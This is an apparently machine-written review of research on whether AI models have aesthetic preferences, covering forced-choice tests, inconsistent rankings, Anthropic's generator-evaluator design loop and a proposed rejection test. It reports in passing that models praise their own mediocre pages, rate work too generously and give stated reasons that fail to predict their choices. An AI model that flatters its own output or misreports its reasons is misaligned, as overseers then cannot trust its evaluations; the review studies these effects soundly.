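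Training on ordinary text can shift a model's preferences without any reward. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, policy briefs and forum threads about why people use AI. They then had the copies choose between tasks that would benefit different parties, in a forced-choice test modelled on that of Wang and colleagues. The original model favoured tasks that helped the user over tasks that helped a third party by 1.57 on the researchers' scale. A copy trained on documents describing users as exploitative favoured them by only 0.15. The pattern was less clear in a second model family.

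Researchers can look for the source of a preference by starting with a base model, the version that exists before training on instructions and feedback. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare and acknowledge that they can't tell which stage of training produced which preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) starts from base models and measures preferences on questions that the later training covered and questions it didn't. With Qwen3-8B, the measure of preference strength averaged 30 to 35 on covered questions, depending on the attribute, and 9 to 20 on the others. The absence of a subject from the training data is therefore only weak evidence that a preference on that subject didn't come from the training.

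Arguing by elimination would work even less well for aesthetic choices. Developers reward models for how their images look and select training images for their looks, so almost any visual leaning could plausibly come from training. An investigator would have to measure the effect of training and subtract it, as the tuning formula does for generators.

The method behind the leisure questions would carry over better. Researchers could collect the pages a design agent makes when the brief leaves the look open, write a brief describing each look, and check whether the agent picks those briefs over equally demanding ones. That would test whether the agent chooses its default style when it has an alternative. They would need to repeat the test in several media, because an agent's free behaviour in one medium may not match its behaviour in another. When Wang and colleagues let models write freely,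 336 of 400 essays were contemplative. When the models had a terminal and web access instead, their activities differed. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

### When models can decline to choose

The models in those experiments had to pick one of the two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models may decline to choose. They tested 24 language models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values mattered more. To measure revealed preferences, they asked it to choose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas in which the values conflict. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so Wang and colleagues probably wouldn't call the choices in them revealed preferences.

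The model had to choose in the forced version but could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the expanded version. The researchers dropped those neutral answers, ranked the 16 values once by the model's stated preferences and once by its choices, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of the match with capability, 16 models |
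|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 ($p=0.47$) |
| Could abstain | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 ($p=0.02$) |
| Could abstain | Could abstain | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 ($p=0.88$) |

The match improved in the second set-up because the models abstained from comparisons where they had little or no leaning. They gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the stated-preference questions, depending on the model. The preferences they still stated better predicted what they chose under pressure.

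In the third set-up, many models were neutral in most of the dilemmas, and a few Mistral models in nearly all of them, so the rankings rested on the dilemmas that remained. If a model takes sides in 5% of the dilemmas, only 150 are left for ranking 16 values, and much of that order will be noise. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the models acted against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the measured match depends heavily on how the experimenter asks.

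Forced choice can make near-indifference look like a preference because it records a choice however slight the leaning behind it. Suppose that a model gives a grey page background a 50.5% chance and an otherwise identical beige one 49.5%. If the experimenter sets the model to give its likeliest answer, as Mahajan and colleagues did, it will pick grey every time it is asked. Swapping the order of the options won't help if the leaning comes from the word "grey" itself. The same test with 16 backgrounds would produce a complete ranking with a clear favourite, even though the model is close to indifferent about all of them.

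The probabilities a language model assigns to its options show indifference even when its answers don't. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats a model as indifferent if each label gets half of the probability, provided that the model has no bias towards the first option. This test works only when the experimenter can see the probabilities.

Even a large, repeatable leaning may have nothing to do with the options. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models make choices while playing described users. In one item, the user picks between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one with the same price, fit and grip. The researchers changed the user from risk-seeking to risk-averse and checked whether the choice of colour moved by more than 15 percentage points. Other items paired different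 traits, such as patience and a taste in sounds.

When the description included a clear preference for one option, at most 3.6% of the choices in the main test moved that far. When it stated that the user had no preference, between 38% and 76% did, depending on the model. The models' answers often correctly stated that the user had no preference, but the colour they chose still depended on the user's attitude to risk. Something similar happened with horizontal and vertical page layouts. The problem is that the split changed with a trait that should have had no bearing on it. An uneven split alone would be no surprise, because a person without a preference also has to pick some phone case. Telling a model to act as a daring art director might produce a reliable preference for bright colours in the same way.

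Letting models decline to choose doesn't solve every problem. When Ren and colleagues offered an "indifferent" option, either the unwanted influence remained strong or, in one model, the option weakened the choices that the description was supposed to affect. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models could answer "none of the above" in selection problems. No model used this answer when a solution existed. When no solution existed, three models used it 56% to 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%. Models can also abstain too often, because a model trained not to take sides may answer "depends" despite having a firm leaning. An experimenter therefore needs to check how a model uses the option, for instance by including pairs of identical pictures and pairs in which one picture is obviously spoiled.

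### One ranking or several

Suppose a model picks a foggy harbour over a neon street, the neon street over a bare white room, and the white room over the foggy harbour. These choices are intransitive, because transitivity requires that if $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, then $A$ beats $C$. No set of scores could produce them, because the harbour would have to score higher than the street, the street higher than the room, and the room higher than the harbour.

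A model that chose at random between the options in each of three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a single cycle proves little. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 for the Quora questions, which is evidence that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. But a model that always picks the first option also chooses at random when the options are in random order, so position bias can cause cycles too. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the work assignments, and the latter is well within chance for 13 models. The researchers prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That's reasonable for measuring how reliably a model behaves, but cycles caused by position bias show nothing about its taste.

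To separate noise from real intransitivity, researchers use the percentages from many repeated choices. If each picture has one score and every choice adds independent noise of the same kind, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } C) \ge \max\{P(A \text{ beats } B),\, P(B \text{ beats } C)\}$$

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one half. Suppose that the harbour beats the street 70% of the time and the street beats the room 60% of the time. The harbour must then beat the room at least 70% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 78%. If it wins only 55% of the time, one ranking with this kind of noise can't explain the choices, even though there is no cycle.

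*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. Each set had 50 items, and the models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings. The researchers rejected a single ranking in nearly every case, and the violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately.

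They propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses a different one on different occasions. The three pictures show how this can produce a cycle:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Harbour | Street | Room |
| Colour | Street | Room | Harbour |
| Simplicity | Room | Harbour | Street |

If the model applies each standard a third of the time, the harbour beats the street, the street beats the room, and the room beats the harbour, each two times out of three. Every standard is transitive, but the combined choices form a cycle. Voting theorists have long known that a group of voters can produce the same kind of cycle even when each voter is consistent.

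Chawla and colleagues built a version of the Bradley-Terry model with up to five rankings. If ranking $k$ governs a share $\pi_k$ of the choices, the effective number of rankings is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k}$$

Two equally common rankings give 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4. Some of the results were:

| Model | Jokes | Whom the car hits | City populations | Half-lives |
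|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |

The researchers also held out some pairs when fitting the rankings, then predicted them. Several rankings usually predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest improvements for the runaway car and the half-lives.

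Judging jokes was the task in the study closest to aesthetic judgement, and the improvement there was small or absent. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that five of the seven models used more than one ranking for jokes, and the fitting procedure had not converged properly for two of those five. The evidence that models use several standards is therefore weaker for humour than for moral dilemmas.

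The half-lives also show that a model can produce several rankings without having several tastes. Qwen 2.5 14B had an effective number of 4.5 there, and nobody would say that it has plural values about isotopes. The researchers attribute such results to persistent confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. A model could be confused about a picture in a similar way, for example if it only sometimes recognised a painting as famous.

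The consistency of the ranking may also depend on the kind of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a user's wishes to six language models and asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms on that user's behalf. Their questions included how much the user would pay at most for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the user would be indifferent between it and a second offer.

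The same set of values should account for both answers. If the user would pay \$260 for a room with a view and \$220 for one without, and both cost \$200, then the plain room would have to be \$40 cheaper to be as attractive. If the model's answer is \$90, the two answers are inconsistent.

All six models failed a joint test of this requirement. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. For each model, the two types of question favoured different offers in one to six of the 48 pairs. Answers to the same type of question agreed more closely than answers to different types. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so these results don't show that they lack their own. But an evaluator in a design loop might give one page a higher score and then pick the other when comparing them side by side.

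### How consistent people are

A defender of machine taste can reply that people are inconsistent too. Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in people in 1969, and the wording of a question is known to change what people say they would pay. Ford and colleagues therefore think the useful question is whether models depart from a single set of values more than people do. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues asked people the questions they asked the models.

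The reply has limits, because Ford and colleagues note in their review of research on people that they mostly violate transitivity among options they value almost equally, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for noise. If a model's choices formed cycles among pictures it otherwise ranked far apart, it would be less consistent than people seem to be.

Another reply is that a person can have more than one standard. A woman who loves both baroque churches and bare concrete chapels might rank two buildings differently depending on whether she is thinking about ornament or light, but she still has taste in architecture. Chawla and colleagues found that human answers about the runaway car also needed more than one ranking. The most common ranking, which covered 59% of the comparisons, protected children and pregnant women, while another, covering 26%, protected doctors and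 executives. Because these answers came from many people, they show that people disagree with one another, not that any one person switches between standards.

This reply is persuasive only if the standards are real patterns in the model's choices. With enough rankings, a statistical model can fit almost any set of choices, including random ones, so a standard found in one set of pictures should also predict choices in another. The reason the model switches between standards matters too. The woman chooses according to what she is attending to, and she can usually say what that is. A model has something like her taste if it consistently applies a standard of simplicity to hospital briefs and a standard of mood to nightclub briefs. If it switches at random from one call to the next, its preference is at most a tendency to use certain standards in certain proportions.

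### What an aesthetic test needs

A test of aesthetic preference should let the model say that it has no preference or reject both options. The option to reject both would distinguish a model that likes one of two posters from a model that dislikes both but dislikes one less. Because models may overuse or neglect these answers, the experimenter should also run a forced-choice version and check whether the preferences a model states freely predict its forced choices.

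The experimenter should vary the kind of question and the role given to the model, as well as the wording. The same pictures should appear in direct choices, separate ratings and trades, because answers to different kinds of question may be inconsistent. If the model prefers muted colours when playing a cautious accountant and bright ones when playing a daring art director, the preference comes from the role.

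The model should also have to work for its choice. An agent could have to build the page it picks, and the experimenter could then increase the work that its favoured look requires. If an agent prefers sparse layouts when both options need ten sections, the experimenter could add sections to the sparse page step by step and record where the agent switches. An agent that switches at 11 sections has a much weaker preference than one that switches only at 20. Nobody knows whether extra work burdens a language model as it does a person. But the tedium experiment shows that the amount of work affects what many models choose, so it can be used to gauge the strength of a preference if the experimenter first measures how strongly each model responds to it.

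People should take the same test, including the reworded questions and the option to abstain. Some of the data may already exist. The ten designers in the poster study by Zhu and colleagues each judged all six pairs among four posters, so their individual votes could show how often one designer's choices form a cycle. A model whose choices formed cycles no more often than theirs would be about as consistent as professional designers.

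## Reports of systems rejecting their own work

Most people who credit a system with taste have watched one discard a draft that looked fine, or have read about such a case, and few have run a choice experiment. The best documented case is the museum page that Claude dropped in its tenth round, which Anthropic described in March 2026. That account describes the loop in more detail than such reports usually do, and how the loop worked explains much of what happened.

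### The museum run

Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wrote Anthropic's guide to prompting for front-end design, built the loop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies him as engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. He wanted Claude to stop producing safe layouts that work but look unremarkable. Asking the model to judge its own pages wasn't enough, because agents confidently praised their work even when a person could see it was mediocre. This happened especially in subjective tasks like design, which have no pass-or-fail test.

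Rajasekaran therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents, a generator and an evaluator. He took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The evaluator still tended to grade generously, because it was also a language model. But he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

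Both agents had the same four criteria in their instructions:

| Criterion | What it covers | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Design quality | Whether colours, type, layout and images combine into a distinct mood and identity | Higher |
| Originality | Whether the page shows deliberate choices, or relies on templates, library defaults and familiar AI patterns | Higher |
| Craft | Hierarchy of type, spacing, colour harmony and contrast | Lower |
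| Functionality | Whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks | Lower |

Rajasekaran doesn't give numerical weights, but he emphasised the first two criteria because Claude already did well on the others. He told the generator to refine the current design after each critique if the scores were going up, and to switch to an entirely different look if the approach wasn't working. Runs of 5 to 15 rounds took up to four hours.

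In the museum run, the ninth round produced a clean, dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran expected. The gallery that replaced it was a room in three-dimensional perspective, with pictures placed irregularly on the walls and doorways that visitors used instead of scrolling. He calls this a kind of creative leap he hadn't seen from a model making a page in one attempt.

### Was the system dissatisfied?

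In a weak sense, a system is dissatisfied whenever a draft falls short of some standard, but that is also true of a spelling checker. The claim that the standard was the system's own is more interesting.

Rajasekaran's observation that Claude tends to praise its own pages when left alone counts against that claim. He made the evaluator sceptical, partly by giving it worked examples of scoring. When he later built a similar loop for whole applications, he repeatedly read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. An evaluator tuned this way will tend to be harsh about the things its engineer dislikes.

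The written criteria could explain the rejection by themselves. They penalised generic work explicitly, and a page with purple gradients over white cards, for instance, would fail on originality. A polished landing page that looks much as expected is likely to lose marks there too. The emphasis on originality could even decide which page wins. Suppose that the evaluator scores two pages out of 10:

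| | Design quality | Originality | Craft | Functionality | Equal weights | First two count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| Gallery | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7.25 | 7.67 |

These scores are invented, but they show that the same judgements can favour either page, depending on weights that the engineer chose.

The criteria didn't ask for a three-dimensional gallery, so the generator did contribute something. But a museum site that looks like a museum is a fairly literal answer to the brief, and Rajasekaran noticed that the generator tended to try more ambitious designs in later rounds. The phrase "museum quality", which pushed designs towards a particular look, may also have played a part, but he doesn't mention whether this run's criteria included it. The wording of the criteria clearly affected the generator directly, since even first-round pages,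 made before any critique, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. The gallery would be better evidence of a preference if the generator also favoured room-like spaces for a bank or a bakery.

The generator may also have replaced the page because its instructions were to refine its approach or switch to another. As Rajasekaran describes it, the generator could not declare the page finished, so replacing the page may not mean that it found the page unacceptable. Scores usually rose over the rounds and then levelled off, so by the tenth round a generator that was simply following instructions might have switched because its scores were flat. The ninth page's scores would help to settle this, but the account of the museum run doesn't include them. If they were still rising, the generator went against its instructions, which would be much more interesting.

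The system may also have dropped the museum page because of a defect, such as a broken menu, rather than because of how it looked. In the application project, one early build looked fine until Rajasekaran tried to play the game inside it and found that the characters didn't respond to the controls. The evaluator's critique would probably show whether the museum page had a similar problem, but the critique is also missing.

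Chance could have produced the switch as well, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Some of Rajasekaran's runs improved a design gradually, and others, like the museum run, changed direction sharply. He doesn't report how many runs he made or how often the generator switched, and he picked the museum run as a "notable example".

That selection weakens the evidence, and it does so more as the number of runs grows. Suppose a system with its own taste would make a striking switch in 10% of runs, and a system without taste would do so in 4%. A striking switch in a randomly chosen run is then 2.5 times as likely with taste as without. But suppose an engineer watches 20 runs and publishes the most striking one. The chance that at least one run contains a striking switch is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%, with taste and $1-0.96^{20}$, or 56%, without it, so the ratio falls to about 1.6.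 With 100 runs it falls to 1.02, and the published story is almost no help in telling the two kinds of system apart.

Finally, the generator may have reproduced a pattern from its training text. Designers often describe tearing up decent work and starting again, and a model could learn both to do this and to talk about it. The account doesn't help test this explanation because it quotes no reason from the generator, and "scrapped" and "reimagined" are Rajasekaran's words. Even a quoted reason would be weak evidence, because a model readily withdrew its criticisms of Romero's essay.

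Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, which may be more useful evidence than the museum story. It means the loop sometimes moved away from the taste of the person who had tuned it. Evaluator errors, random variation or a lean towards complexity in the generator could explain this. If the later pages departed from his taste in the same direction across runs, that would at least be a consistent lean to investigate.

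In the application project, Rajasekaran removed one component of the loop at a time and checked what changed, which is a good way to find out which parts matter. He doesn't report doing this with the museum brief. Removing the option to switch or the originality criterion, for example, would be a first step towards a controlled version of the rejection test.

### A coding model with something like taste

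Reports of taste also come from users who keep no record of trials. Siegler's *Tasty AI* quotes a February 2026 essay by Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company OthersideAI, which credits the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with something that felt "like taste". Shumer writes that the newest models seem to have an intuitive sense of the right decision, "not just the technically correct one". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents the model as a system for long tasks involving research and tools.

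In the Fortune version of *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) describes asking an AI for an app and leaving it to work. He says it writes the code, opens the app and clicks through it. If it "doesn't like how something looks or feels", it makes changes until it is satisfied. He writes that the result is usually perfect, but he doesn't include a prompt, a rejected draft or a count of attempts. He also says he walks away from the computer for hours, so it isn't clear how much of the revising he watched.

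Shumer's review of the same model, *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (2026), published six days earlier, makes the claim look less surprising. He praises the model's judgement because, when a prompt is ambiguous, it tends to choose what he would have chosen. The proxy view predicts this kind of agreement with a user. He adds that AI companies pay a lot of money for data that teaches judgement and taste. He also says that visual styling is not one of the model's strengths and that he prefers two rival models for it, so the taste he has in mind seems to be mostly about engineering decisions.

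The two pieces also differ on how much guidance the model gets. In the essay, Shumer describes the outcome he wants in plain English and leaves. In the review, he writes extremely detailed prompts and sets pass-or-fail tests in advance, and the model keeps working until it passes them. If he used such tests for the app, some of the standards it had to meet before the model was "satisfied" were his.

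Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objects that Shumer provides no data for his claim that such systems build complex apps without errors. His objection is about reliability, but it applies at least as strongly to taste, which is harder to check than whether an app works. Siegler himself is doubtful about AI taste and regards the human-made data that models learn from as their proxy for it.

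### Judging a flaw and fixing it

When a system revises a page and improves it, an observer may infer that the system saw what was wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-BENCH*, tested whether the ability to improve a page goes together with the ability to see its faults. They had 51 professional designers rate 1,395 working web pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, such as colour and layout. They removed the ratings of seven designers who had given every page the same extreme score.

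Twelve models attempted four tasks. In the scoring task, they rated the pages, as the designers had done. For the next two tasks, a program broke one or more of 13 design rules on each page, producing 660 pairs of clean and spoiled pages. In the diagnosis task, a model saw both versions and had to identify the spoiled one, name the aspects affected and mark where the flaws were. In the repair task, it received the spoiled page's code, a screenshot and its own diagnosis, and had to fix the code. Software then checked whether the flaws were gone and the rest of the page was intact. In the last task, the models designed pages from written briefs. GPT-5.4 rated the results, and the researchers adjusted its ratings to match the designers' scale.

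Results for five of the seven frontier models were:

| Model | Scoring: correlation with designers | Picked the spoiled page | Fully correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Rating of own designs (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% | 3.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% | 3.17 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.57 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% | 3.18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.54 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% | 3.08 |
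| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.57 | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% | 3.09 |

Qwen3.7-Plus tied for the highest correlation with the designers' ratings but had the lowest repair rate of the seven models, so scoring pages well didn't imply repairing them well. The correlations are better than they look, because the designers agreed only modestly with one another. The average of three designers' ratings had a reliability of about 0.64, so even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.64}$, or 0.8.

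Claude Opus 5 usually identified the spoiled page but gave a fully correct diagnosis only a quarter of the time. To be fully correct, it had to name every affected aspect and mark every flaw without a false alarm. It did so on 37.4% of pages with a single flaw and 1.7% of pages with the most flaws. A model can therefore recognise that a page is worse without being able to identify what made it worse.

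To measure how closely judgement and repair went together, Deng and colleagues used the phi coefficient. Let $r_1$ be the repair rate on pages that a model judged correctly (the right version and the right aspects), and $r_0$ the rate on the others. If the model judged a share $j$ of all pages correctly and repaired a share $r$, then

$$\phi = (r_1 - r_0)\sqrt{\frac{j(1-j)}{r(1-r)}}$$

The score is zero when judging a page correctly makes no difference to a model's chance of repairing it. The frontier models scored between 0.07 and 0.44, which Deng and colleagues call a clear gap between judgement and action.

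The gap is real, but phi exaggerates it. Suppose a model judges 40% of pages correctly, repairs 75% of all pages, and has a phi of 0.32, the same as Claude Opus 5. It then repairs 92% of the pages it judged correctly and 64% of the others, so correct judgement helps considerably, but the model often repairs pages it misjudged. Even if it repaired every page it judged correctly, phi would be only 0.47, because it would still repair many of the others.

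Removing the screenshots cut Qwen3.8-Max's repair rate from 54.7% to 25.3%, but Kimi K3's fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, so Kimi K3 must have been working mostly from the code and its earlier diagnosis. A revision that improves how a page looks is therefore weak evidence that the system was responding to the page's appearance.

The scores that guide a loop may also miss small changes in quality. Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max gave the spoiled version of a page the same overall score as the clean one about 85% of the time. The program had changed only a few elements on each page, and the designers didn't rate the spoiled versions, so the designers might also have given many of them the same score. But if other evaluators miss small changes too, scores in a loop could stay flat while the page gets slightly better or worse. A generator instructed to switch when an approach isn't working might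 then drop a page that was still improving.

The same study casts some doubt on whether models are especially generous to their own work. GPT-5.4 rated the original pages, which included pages from 386 web domains, 0.81 points higher than the designers did. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also overrated ordinary photographs in the study of beauty and bodily feeling. Rajasekaran may have been seeing general leniency. Testing this would require comparing a model's ratings of its own pages with its ratings of other pages that designers consider equally good.

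Giving models more chances to revise didn't reliably produce better pages either. Deng and colleagues gave the seven frontier models a version of Anthropic's coding tool that let them write and edit in several steps. The ratings rose for three models and fell for four, all ending between 3.03 and 3.13. They ended so close together partly because the adjustment to the designers' scale pulls uncertain ratings towards the average. Still, the result suggests that Rajasekaran's improvements came more from his criteria and tuned evaluator than from repetition.

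AUV-Bench measures how well a model finds and fixes violations of design rules. It can't show which of two pages a model would prefer if both follow all the rules.

### Can a system explain why it rejected a draft?

Suppose the generator had written, "I dropped the landing page because it felt generic." To rely on this explanation, an investigator would need to know how well models describe the objectives behind their choices. Nobody seems to have tested this for design, but *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested it for medical decisions.

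Language models read patient information in four areas: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had a given condition. Separately, they chose between diagnosing it, ruling it out and deferring the decision. A false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, a missed illness $c_{FN}$ and a deferral $c_D$, so the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

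A consistent decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.4 for a deferral. If the chance of illness is 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 for diagnosing the illness, 0.5 for ruling it out and 0.4 for deferring, so deferring is best. If the loss for deferring were 0.6, ruling out the illness would be best. Many such choices reveal the relative losses that a model acts on.

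The researchers inferred those costs from each model's decisions and also asked the model to state them. They then checked how many decisions each set of costs would predict:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

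The models tended to overstate how much more weight they gave a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the general task raised Llama's match to 60.4%, about the same as with the inferred costs, but lowered DeepSeek's to 32.4%.

The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they had to predict. Some models also deferred almost every time in some areas, and any set of costs with a low cost for deferring will predict those decisions. Stating numerical costs is also probably harder than naming a reason. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the differences were large for three of the four, so a model's stated reason needs checking against its behaviour.

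An engineer with good logs could do this for a design loop. Let $s_k$ be the score on criterion $k$ in one round. The engineer could then fit

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{switch})}{P(\text{refine})} = a + \sum_{k=1}^{4} b_k s_k$$

to the generator's decisions. The values of $b_k$ show which scores predict a switch. If the generator keeps citing originality but only the functionality score makes a difference, its explanation is probably wrong. Twenty runs of ten rounds would supply 180 decisions, since the generator makes one between each pair of rounds. The formula would need extra terms for the trend in the scores, because Rajasekaran's instructions mentioned it.

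The medical study also shows that an instruction doesn't fully determine what a model does. When the researchers told GPT-5 which costs to use, its implied costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The instruction to refine or switch is therefore a likely but not certain cause of the museum reversal.

A model became more decisive when the prompt included its own earlier estimate of the probability, so asking for a reason before the decision might also change its choice. An investigator should ask for reasons after the decision, and should also compare runs with and without the request, because an explanation in one round could influence the next.

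### What a useful report would record

An anecdote can show that something is possible. The museum run refutes anyone who thinks that a language model never abandons a polished page, and it suggests what to test next. It can't show how often this happens or why. Rajasekaran's report is much more useful than Shumer's for the second question because it describes the criteria and the instruction to switch, but both leave a lot out:

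| | Museum run | Shumer's app |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Summarised | Paraphrased |
| Other instructions | Four criteria and the rule for switching, mostly paraphrased | None given |
| Drafts | Ninth and tenth described | None |
| Scores and critiques | None for this run | None |
| Number of runs | Not given | Not given |
| Who chose the example | The engineer who built the loop | The user |

A useful report would quote every prompt in full, including the system instructions and the worked examples given to the evaluator, because a phrase like "museum quality" can change the look of the output. It would name the model version and include every draft in order, with its scores and critique, so readers could check whether the rejected page had a defect and whether the scores had stopped improving. It would also state what ended the run, since a system that must use all its rounds of revision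 will keep revising whatever it has made.

The report should give the total number of runs, including the dull ones, and explain who chose the example and how. Ideally, the engineer would choose which run to publish before starting, for instance by promising to publish the third run whatever happens in it. In the earlier example, a striking switch in that run would be 2.5 times as likely if the system had its own taste as if it did not. If the engineer instead published the most striking of 100 runs, a striking switch would be only 1.02 times as likely.

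## A test that could separate preference from optimisation

Better records of runs like the museum one would rule out some explanations, but they would not control which drafts the system saw or what its developers rewarded. An experiment can control both. Nobody seems to have run one on aesthetic choices, so the protocol here is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used separately. It involves checking whether a system rejects the same drafts twice, subtracting what the raters and the reference model explain, retraining copies on altered ratings, and testing any remaining tendency under pressure. It suits design agents best because they can both make pages and reject them.

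### Step one: rejecting the same drafts twice

The researchers collect 200 finished page drafts for ordinary briefs. Software and human testers check the drafts and exclude any with a broken menu, unreadable text or a missing requirement. Otherwise, the agent might reject pages simply because they don't work.

Drafts that pass can still differ in ways other than looks, such as how much text they contain. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of aesthetic scorers, deals with this by changing one attribute within a single image, in seven graded doses, and leaving the other pixels alone. Editing can introduce flaws of its own, so the audit measures those too and fits

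$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{base}} + \beta\cdot\text{attribute} + \gamma\cdot\text{artefact}$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ is the starting level, $\beta$ is the effect of the attribute, and $\gamma$ is the effect of editing damage. Researchers could make some of the 200 drafts the same way, by rendering one page at seven colour strengths and measuring how much contrast the text loses. They could then tell an agent that dislikes strong colours from one that dislikes hard-to-read text.

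The agent receives the brief and the drafts, with instructions that it may keep all, some or none of the drafts. The instructions don't mention beauty, originality or style, and they don't give the agent a role to play. The agent has to be free to keep everything, because a forced choice can make near-indifference look like a preference. The researchers also include ten obviously broken drafts, which don't count towards the result, to check that the agent is willing to reject anything.

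In a new session, with no memory of the first, the agent sees the 200 drafts again. The researchers have renamed, reordered and slightly recropped them, and mixed in unfamiliar drafts by other systems. They don't tell the agent who made each draft or that it has judged any of them before.

The order of the items and their file names can decide the result. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, audited the first version of their own test, in which three experts had picked the better item in each of 250 pairs. The better item was in slot A in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "A" would get that score. A program that looked for a telltale word in the file names scored 91.2%. Both programs would also give the same answers every time if the order and names stayed the same. In a subset of 107 pairs, shuffling reduced the share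 of better items in slot A from 91.6% to 49.5%. Anyone running the rejection test should first try such programs on it and confirm that they agree with themselves only by chance.

The pairs were also mostly too easy. All three experts agreed on 247 of the 250, and all five models tested matched the experts on every pair of books, brand designs and technical items. The models differed only on the visual pairs, such as posters and photographs, where they scored between 84% and 91%. When every model gets everything right in a category, Wu and colleagues advise treating that category as unmeasured rather than solved.

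The benchmark was designed around expert agreement because it measures the ability to tell good work from bad under a written rubric. A preference test needs drafts on which competent designers disagree, because an agent that rejects only what every designer rejects may just be recognising poor work. Dropping pairs with less than 60% agreement, as the benchmark does, would therefore be a mistake here. The rule also excluded nothing in the original test, because when three people choose between two items, at least two-thirds of them always agree.

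Suppose that the agent rejects 60 of the 200 drafts at first. On the second pass, it rejects 48 of those 60 and 10 of the other 140. These numbers are invented, but they show how to score the test:

| | Rejected on second pass | Kept on second pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected at first | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Kept at first | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

The agent made the same decision both times for 178 drafts, or 89%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The agent rejected 30% of the drafts on the first pass and 29% on the second, so two unrelated sets of decisions would agree on $0.30\times0.29+0.70\times0.71$, or 58.4%, of the drafts. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agent got from chance towards perfect agreement:

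$$\kappa = \frac{0.89-0.584}{1-0.584} \approx 0.74$$

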